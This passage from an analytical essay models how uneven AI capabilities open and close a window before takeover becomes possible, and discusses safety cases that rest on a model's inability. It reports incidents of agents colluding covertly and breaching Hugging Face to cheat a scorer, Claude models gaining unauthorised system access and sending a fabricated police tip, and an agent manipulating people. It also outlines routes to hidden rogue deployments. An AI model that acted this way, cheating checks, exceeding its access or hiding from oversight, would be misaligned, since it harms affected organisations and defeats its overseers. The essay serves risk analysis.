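Now suppose that in year 2 a researcher finds a method that takes C straight to 100, much as o1 removed a long-standing weakness in mathematics. The window closes four years earlier, but A is only at 150, so its surplus is 50 instead of 150.

More generally, if C starts at *c* and gains *g* points a year, the window lasts (100 − *c*)/*g* years. The surplus in A is 25 times that number.

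| C's gain per year | Length of the window | Surplus in A |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 years | 50 |
| 20 | 3 years | 75 |
| 10 | 6 years | 150 |
| 5 | 12 years | 300 |

Each extra year of protection therefore adds 25 points to the surplus. Whether the extra year is worth this depends on how people use it and how much the surplus matters. If A is hacking, and a system at 150 can already break into everything that matters, another 100 points may make little difference. If A is weapons research, the extra points could determine whether people have any chance of fighting back.

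A surplus can also close the window early if it makes up for part of the missing ability. Suppose that each point of surplus in A lowers the level of C that a takeover needs by 0.2. The requirement for C then falls by 5 points a year while C rises by 10, and they meet when

40 + 10*t* = 100 − 5*t*,

which is in year 4. C is only at 80 by then, so a developer who was waiting for it to reach 100 would think that two years remained.

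Better defences lengthen the window. If people raise the required level of C by 5 points a year and the surplus doesn't lower it, C catches up in year 12. If each point of surplus still lowers the requirement by 0.2, the two effects cancel out, and people would have to keep improving their defences just to keep the window at its original six years.

### Speeding everything up

Greenblatt guessed that fully automated research would produce four or five years of AI progress in one. If all three abilities improved five times as fast, the window would shrink from six years to about 14 months, but the surplus in A would still be 150 points, so people would have much less time to prepare for the same system. If only A and B sped up, the window would still last six years, and the surplus in A would reach 750.

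Kokotajlo once overlooked a similar effect, a mistake he corrected in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had argued that a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning enough of an advantage to take over the world, by keeping a lead of between a few months and three years over its rivals. He later realised that a lead measured in years shrinks when everybody speeds up. If all projects make discoveries ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many secret discoveries to stay three years ahead.

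The length of the window affects how people can respond to AI. A government that takes two years to pass a law could pass one in a six-year window, but not in a 14-month one.

### Gradual progress and sudden danger

In the model, every ability improves steadily, but the system goes from being unable to take over to being able to in year 6. Some people who worry about takeover conclude that gradual progress is less reassuring than it looks. They argue that what matters is whether AI can outwit people, and that this could change quickly even if its intelligence rises slowly. The last missing ability could then turn a fairly safe system into a dangerous one.

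Two of their examples come from Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic. One is chess, where Jones says programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later.

These numbers don't quite fit together. Under the usual rating formula, a player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the player's rating lead. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the computer would have scored only about 66%. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, however, chess programs made a jump in 2007 that was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. That is roughly the missing amount. The rating figures are rounded, but chess looks less like steady progress with a sudden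 result and more like steady progress plus a jump.

Jones's other example is the horse. Steam engines improved for about two centuries without replacing horses, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. But the cars and tractors that replaced them mostly ran on petrol engines, which were much lighter than steam engines, so the horse is a better example of a last missing piece than of steady progress. Horse numbers also fell by about 11% a year over those 20 years, slowly enough that anyone tracking them would have noticed the decline well before it was complete.

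METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate for AI. With the equation given earlier and *β* = 1, a model's horizon has to grow 81-fold for its success rate on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%. That takes a little over six doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is flatter, with *β* around 0.6, and at that value the same rise takes about three and a half years.

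This roughly matches METR's evidence, cited in MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT researchers present their work as a challenge to the prevailing view. But even if METR is right, a few years would give people time to notice the change.

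Chess and horses also involve a single contest, so they can't show what happens when several abilities have to come together. For that, the argument relies on the abilities relevant to takeover arriving at different times. Some people who make this argument expect the abilities to arrive close together, because they all depend on general intelligence. If so, the window would be short and the surplus small. If one ability lagged far behind, people could study the others for years, but those would be much stronger by the end. Neither case is very comforting, but they call for different preparations.

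### MacAskill's crucial period

The philosopher Will MacAskill is more optimistic about gradual progress. His main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. A passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion of the book, sets out his view. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI becoming vastly more intelligent almost at once.)

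MacAskill thinks large, sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. He accepts that AI could go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, but he thinks the book skips over this "crucial period". In that time, people could use AI to help make the next generation of AI safe, and would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He imagines people first controlling an AI slightly below AGI, then working with that AI to control AGI, and so on.

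He also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who agrees that people must get it right the first time an AI could take over, but thinks they can learn something from experiments and failures before then.

One reply to MacAskill compares AI to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it becomes big enough for a coup, and the general's loyalty before then is weak evidence of what he'll do afterwards. The comparison is partly right, because a general who wants power has every reason to behave until he can win. But people who have watched him for six years will know a lot about how he plans, whom he talks to and what he is bad at, and they can stop sending him soldiers.

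In the model, people in year 5 could study systems with A and B far above 100, but not one that also had C. How much they learned would depend partly on what C was.

If C is physical skill, AI systems could spend years helping with safety research before the window closed. If C is the judgement needed for open-ended research, which the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues lacked, MacAskill's plan is in more trouble, because AI would become very useful for making other AI safe at about the same time as it became able to take over. So whether the crucial period helps depends on the order in which abilities arrive as well as how fast they arrive.

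The length of the period isn't guaranteed either, because gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. The blog was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

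In the same discussion of the book, one participant argued that engineers make cars safer bit by bit and that safety only has to be good enough. Another replied with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster got too cold to hold back hot gas. A seal either works or it doesn't, so steady improvements to the rest of the rocket wouldn't have saved the shuttle. Both arguments can be right. Most improvements help a little, but people's defences could still fail at one neglected point, just as an AI's plan could fail because it lacked one ability.

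### Whether uneven progress averages out

The window might not be very long even if individual abilities improve in bursts. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that each ability improves quickly when somebody starts working on it seriously, then levels off once the easy discoveries have been made. Kokotajlo agreed to some extent, but suggested that the bursts might cancel out. Because a takeover needs many abilities, the overall ability to take over might grow smoothly, and at a similar pace in different companies and countries, though he wasn't sure.

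If a takeover needs every ability, the slowest one to arrive matters more than the average, even though bursts cancel out in an average. Suppose that ten abilities are missing, that each takes five years to arrive on average, and that the chance of a missing ability arriving in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. On average, the first arrives after six months, the ninth after nearly ten years and the tenth after nearly 15, so the wait between the last two is five years.

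Real abilities probably arrive closer together than that. The same training improves several at once, and companies concentrate on whatever is holding their products back. An AI also doesn't need all ten if some have substitutes. The stronger these effects are, the more plausible Kokotajlo's suggestion is. The evidence on transfer suggests these effects are real but doesn't show that they are strong enough to make abilities arrive together.

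The window could also be shorter if several companies' systems have different strengths. Suppose a second company's system has C at 70 and A at 40, and each ability gains 10 points a year. Like the first company's system, it can't take over on its own before year 6. But its C reaches 100 in year 3, when the first company's system already has A and B. If the two systems worked together, they could take over in year 3 instead of year 6.

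Models from different companies would have to find each other, communicate and keep their cooperation secret, which is itself a demanding ability. Even so, looking at one company's models at a time could mislead people about how long the window is.

### Toner on the order of arrival

Toner thinks people pay too much attention to where AI progress will end up and not enough to the order and timing of abilities along the way. She also recommends asking how intensively people can use each ability. Some may be easy to use 100,000 times as much, while others remain hard to use at all.

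Toner illustrates this with a simulation of hot and cold fluid mixing between two plates. The fluid will obviously end up at one even temperature, but first it forms swirls, with very hot and very cold patches that last surprisingly long. She also quotes Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who is wary of people who extend a trend to its end point and assume the route there doesn't matter.

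Bostrom's six superpowers alone could arrive in 720 different orders. Toner's practical concern is that the order affects who gains power, who feels threatened, and who can manage the situation, which in turn influences how people develop AI next.

The order could also affect what people see during the window. If AI systems become able to conceal their plans late, people may catch them making clumsy ones, but if that ability arrives early, people may see very little and relax.

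Toner's most useful suggestion is that, if progress stays uneven, people should push the use of AI for safety research and cyberdefence as hard as they can now, so that these end up among its strengths. If AI improved evenly, it might make sense to wait for better models before using them for this work. She also thinks lasting unevenness is a good sign for AI control, in which people use AI systems to monitor and restrict others they don't trust.

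Her advice is easier to follow for cyberdefence than for safety research, because a company can measure how many software flaws a model finds and fixes. But a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for itself. Advancing cyberdefence could therefore raise A as well as strengthen people's defences, and the benefit depends on whether people repair their systems faster than AI learns to attack them.

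### Finding the last gap

A developer who knew which ability would arrive last could watch it closely, test it often and avoid training for it. This is easy in the model, where the table shows that C is behind, but nobody knows what the table should look like in reality.

In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the field is largely "flying blind". Minor adjustments to current methods might be enough for superintelligence, or important obstacles might remain. The book's critics would probably agree with this, though they disagree about what follows from it.

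In One Useful Thing, Mollick names memory, real-time learning and physical action as possible next bottlenecks, and he expects little warning when AI companies overcome one. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggested that the last step might only require running a language model continuously, giving it long-term memory, and adding a monitor that resets it when it goes wrong. The model wouldn't get any smarter, but "it could get agenty overnight". Someone replied that the AI would still need people to maintain its data centres. If that is right, the last gap is physical, and giving AI long-term memory wouldn't close the window.

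Learning from experience would be an especially dangerous last gap to close, because an AI that could learn on the job could use that ability to fix its other weaknesses. It would already have an enormous range of knowledge and superhuman speed, so its surplus would be large from the start. A new learning method could also come from a small team with a good idea, which governments would find harder to monitor than a giant training run.

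But new methods usually start out working badly. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning models by November 2023, about ten months before it introduced o1. A crude version of the last ability would give people some warning, unless the other abilities were so strong that a crude version was enough for a takeover.

Poor tests make the length of the window harder to estimate. Suppose C starts at 60 but appears to be at 40 because the test uses bad software, as happened with the ARC-AGI-3 games. The window then closes in year 4 instead of year 6. If the surplus in A also makes up for part of C, it closes after two years and eight months. Such an error matters more the slower C improves. A 20-point error shortens the warning by two years if C improves by 10 points a year, and by four years if it improves by 5.

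Morris and colleagues argue that measuring a model's whole profile matters for safety and governance, and regular measurements would make this kind of mistake less likely. But a profile can only include abilities that someone has thought of and knows how to test. Suppose a takeover also needs a fourth ability, D, which nobody measures. When C reaches 100, no takeover happens because D is still missing. People might decide that the fears about C were exaggerated and stop worrying, and then D might improve without anyone noticing.

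Researchers could look for hidden gaps by filling the known ones artificially. In a contained exercise, a skilled person could do the planning for an AI system that plans badly, while the AI did everything else. If the pair still failed, something other than planning must be missing. If they succeeded, planning might be the last gap for that kind of task, and how easily they succeeded would give a rough idea of the surplus.

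Such exercises could cover tasks like breaking into a test network or running a deceptive online campaign against volunteers, but not a whole takeover. The human helper might also unintentionally supply more than planning. An experienced hacker would probably notice the AI's other mistakes and work around them, which would make the AI look more capable than it was.

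## What unreliability protects against and what it does not

In those exercises, a person deliberately compensates for the AI's weaknesses. The case for relying on capability gaps is that an AI attempting a real takeover couldn't count on such help.

A takeover requires a long plan that draws on many abilities, carried out while people try to stop it. If an AI can't do an essential part, it needs a person to do it, and that person can refuse or raise the alarm. If it has every ability but some of them are unreliable, it will probably make a mistake that gives the plan away.

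Morris and colleagues make a cautious version of this claim. A very uneven system may be a specialist that can't carry out complicated plans across several fields by itself. It would depend on people to fill its gaps, and they would probably supervise it more closely. Such a system therefore "arguably" poses less risk of escaping control than an even one. The researchers have no data on this and call for studies of how unevenness relates to real harm.

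They also describe an opposite danger, the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend that carries out orders without understanding them. A system that is superhuman at coding but lacks common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Uneven capabilities make a takeover harder, but they could also make accidents more likely.

### When mistakes and dependence protect people

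A mistake stops a takeover only if somebody notices it and acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 20 mistakes that could expose its plan. If people notice half of them and act on half of those, each mistake has a 25% chance of ending the plan, and the chance that the plan survives all 20 is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

If people notice only one mistake in ten, and still act on half of those, the chance is

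0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The AI is equally clumsy in both cases.

People do miss such signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Dependence on people has a similar weakness, because people may not know what they are helping with. Toner thinks teams of humans and AI may stay useful for a long time, with the humans making up for what the AI does badly. But an employee who fixes an agent's mistakes all day would also fix them if the agent had a plan of its own. Morris and colleagues add that users may trust a system too much, because its strengths lead them to overestimate its weakest abilities.

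The claim that unreliability protects against AI takeover is most convincing for an AI that has to ask strangers for suspicious favours, and much less convincing for one that already works inside a company, where people routinely give it computing power, access and corrections.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

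The breach happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI wrote that most of it was carried out by an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated without permission, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

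The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. They had already found a way to get the answers, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer. The scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so all this work was "for naught", as Platformer put it.

| What a takeover needs | What the agents did in July |
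|---|---|
| Cooperation | About 700 joined one attack, and some gave up on their own tasks to help the others |
| Long projects | Work carried on after individual agents had finished, but the investigators studied only one week |
| Judgement | Agents put enormous effort into beating a check that didn't exist |
| Secrecy | They were mostly concerned with the scorer, and Hugging Face caught them |
| Keeping control | Hugging Face contained the attack |

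The first two rows weaken the claim that unreliability is protective. If a group can continue a project after its members drop out, a takeover may not need any single agent that can work reliably for months. The third row supports the claim, because hundreds of copies acted on the same false belief and having so many of them didn't correct it.

Cotra was much more alarmed. Compared with the cheating known to researchers six months earlier, she wrote, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant a takeover that begins inside an AI company. In late August, she expected that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation there within six months. Those agents might then recruit newer, more capable models, and the company would hand over more and more of its work to AI systems. Eventually governments and armies might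 depend on the same systems, which would let the agents seize power by force.

Readers of the post pressed her on how this would happen. One listed routes such as superhuman persuasion, a sudden robot coup and threats with a biological weapon, and thought most would be unavailable within six months. Another took her to be forecasting only the hidden operation on that timescale. This reading seems right, and it makes the forecast less extreme than the 50% figure suggests.

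The figure is an impression of how much worse the agents' behaviour had become, covering their numbers, cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive. It doesn't measure how hard the remaining steps would be, and the last missing ability could be the hardest to gain.

Another reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information or influencing the scorer helped them do it. If so, agents like these might have had no interest in power once the test ended. But Cotra's scenario doesn't require agents to start with a lasting desire for power. Wanting to cheat undisturbed on many future tests would be reason enough to stay hidden.

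I think the breach is therefore stronger evidence of what agents may attempt than of what they could achieve against a society trying to stop them.

### Accidents in other tests

Anthropic has found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. The company's first search of its records missed one of the four, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

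People disagree about how much the models are to blame for the incidents. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

If Claude did believe that its targets were simulated, its weakness was failing to recognise that they were real. This would be a serious handicap in a takeover, since the AI couldn't tell a real attempt from a test. But it would also have let the models break into real companies, whereas a more perceptive model with good intentions would have stopped.

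A smaller case fits the Golem Problem even better. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make and run examples of how to use web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the message went to spam and never reached the investigators.

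The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of its scale for loss-of-control risk. One of them was a Claude agent that manipulated people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that in every case a model acted on real systems without specific permission. None of these models tried to gain lasting power, so the incidents reveal little about whether AI could take over. But they are good evidence that unreliable agents can do real harm long before a takeover is possible.

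### Safety arguments that rest on inability

AI companies also use weaknesses as evidence that their models are safe. The argument usually has four parts:

1. Some catastrophe would require a particular ability.
2. The model did badly on tests of that ability.
3. The tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
4. The model, and the tools people give it, won't improve much before the next test.

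This kind of argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. A model that can't plan more than a day ahead can't carry out a month-long plot, even if that were its goal.

Companies rarely rely on inability alone to argue that their models are safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the company's safety case published in October 2025, put the risk that its models' own harmful actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage if they did.

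Outside evaluators also rely on inability. METR (2026) cited the model's time horizon as part of its evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to survive a serious investigation.

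Some invented numbers show how much such an argument can weaken when a gap closes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it would try, and a 20% chance that safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model certainly has the ability and the other two chances stay the same, the risk rises to 1%.

The real increase could be larger, because the other two numbers partly depend on the first. Developers infer a model's goals from its behavior, and a model that is good at deception could behave well until it mattered. It would probably also be better at defeating safeguards. If the chance of trying rises to 10% and the chance of failed safeguards to 40%, the risk is 4%, forty times the original figure. Anthropic lists related worries among the limitations of its case, including that its models may have stronger covert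 abilities than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

### How quickly these arguments expire

Suppose a developer argues that a model can't run a month-long operation because its 50% time horizon is 16 hours. A month is roughly 160 hours of work, so the horizon would have to grow tenfold. At four months per doubling, that takes

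4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 13 months.

If the true horizon was 32 hours, it takes only about nine. METR can't measure horizons reliably above 16 hours, so an error of this size is quite possible. The real margin could also be longer, because a 50% success rate would be far too low for most plots and software tasks are an imperfect guide to them.

A recent dispute shows how late a correction can come. In August, Anthropic reported on the risks from its mid-July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but judged it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Nearly four months had passed since mid-July, almost long enough for time horizons to double again, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

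Well-informed people may also have underestimated the pace. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, according to Mowshowitz, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling. METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, so Greenblatt may have been nearly right. But anyone who used his forecast to schedule the next test might have scheduled it too late.

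Outside checks are limited by the evaluators' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the spring assessment, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving what METR published about it, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings. METR had much more access for its November review of automated research, which is one reason to give that review more weight.

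Inability is still useful evidence. In 2023, it was probably the best reason to think that GPT-4 wouldn't take over the world. But a finding that a model can't do something should come with an estimate of how far short the model fell and a date for testing again.

### Would a superintelligent AI still make costly mistakes?

A safety argument based on AI's mistakes might seem to hold for longer, since even a superintelligent system would make some. This fits Toner's suggestion that AI may keep getting better while still failing in important ways. Morris and colleagues also expect AI's abilities to remain uneven, though they accept that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked.

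Even a system far more careful than people is likely to make serious mistakes if it makes many more decisions. Suppose a person makes one serious mistake in every 100 important decisions, and an AI makes one in every 10,000. If the AI makes 1,000 times as many decisions, it will still make ten times as many serious mistakes. It might also take on harder problems that nobody has experience with. The Go program KataGo shows that a superhuman system can have a disastrous blind spot.

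A mistake loses a game only if the opponent can exploit it. Chess grandmasters make errors that other grandmasters exploit but beginners don't notice. An AI that was far better than people at strategy could make many errors that people don't notice and still win. Only errors that people can recognise in time would protect them, and those are also the errors that customers complain about and developers fix.

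An AI's mistakes would not necessarily be good for people. An AI that overestimated its chances might attempt a takeover too early and fail, perhaps after releasing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. A superintelligent system with no wish for power could cause a disaster through one bad decision if people had put it in charge of something important. The prospect that AI systems will keep making mistakes therefore offers some hope about takeover, but it is also a reason to worry about most other risks from AI.

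### Using the time

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both a model's floor and its peaks. AI companies' safety policies mostly focus on peaks, such as dangerous skill in hacking or biology. The researchers argue that a rising floor is also a warning, because complicated attacks combine several abilities and a stronger general base makes new peaks more likely. Governments can use fast-growing peaks to decide where to prepare first. If AI suddenly became much better at finding software flaws, for instance, power grids and banks would need protection before attackers caught up.

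For takeover, it would be more useful to track the weakest of the abilities that have no good substitute, such as long-term planning and concealment, than a model's weakest ability overall. Its weakest ability might be reading clocks, which would reveal nothing about its planning. METR wants regular outside assessments throughout the industry and tentatively plans to repeat its spring exercise in late 2026, which would at least show how quickly the earlier findings had become outdated.

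Toner's advice to push safety and defensive uses of AI early extends to biodefence. She also expects organisations that can quickly change how they work to gain most from AI. That is a problem for defence, because hospitals, power companies and government departments rarely change quickly.

In November, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned that the country's defences weren't keeping up with AI-enabled cyber threats, and called for faster development and deployment of defensive AI tools (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). They pointed to flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on.

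The PHP case also shows that defenders need to repair flaws safely as well as find them. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline in October after researchers disclosed critical vulnerabilities in the language. In *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions that some of November's computer failures came from the rush to install repairs. AI can find flaws much faster than most organisations can safely fix them, so defenders would gain more from AI that also tests and installs the repairs without breaking anything. Such AI would have to be reliable, and that reliability would make an agent more dangerous if it ever worked against people.
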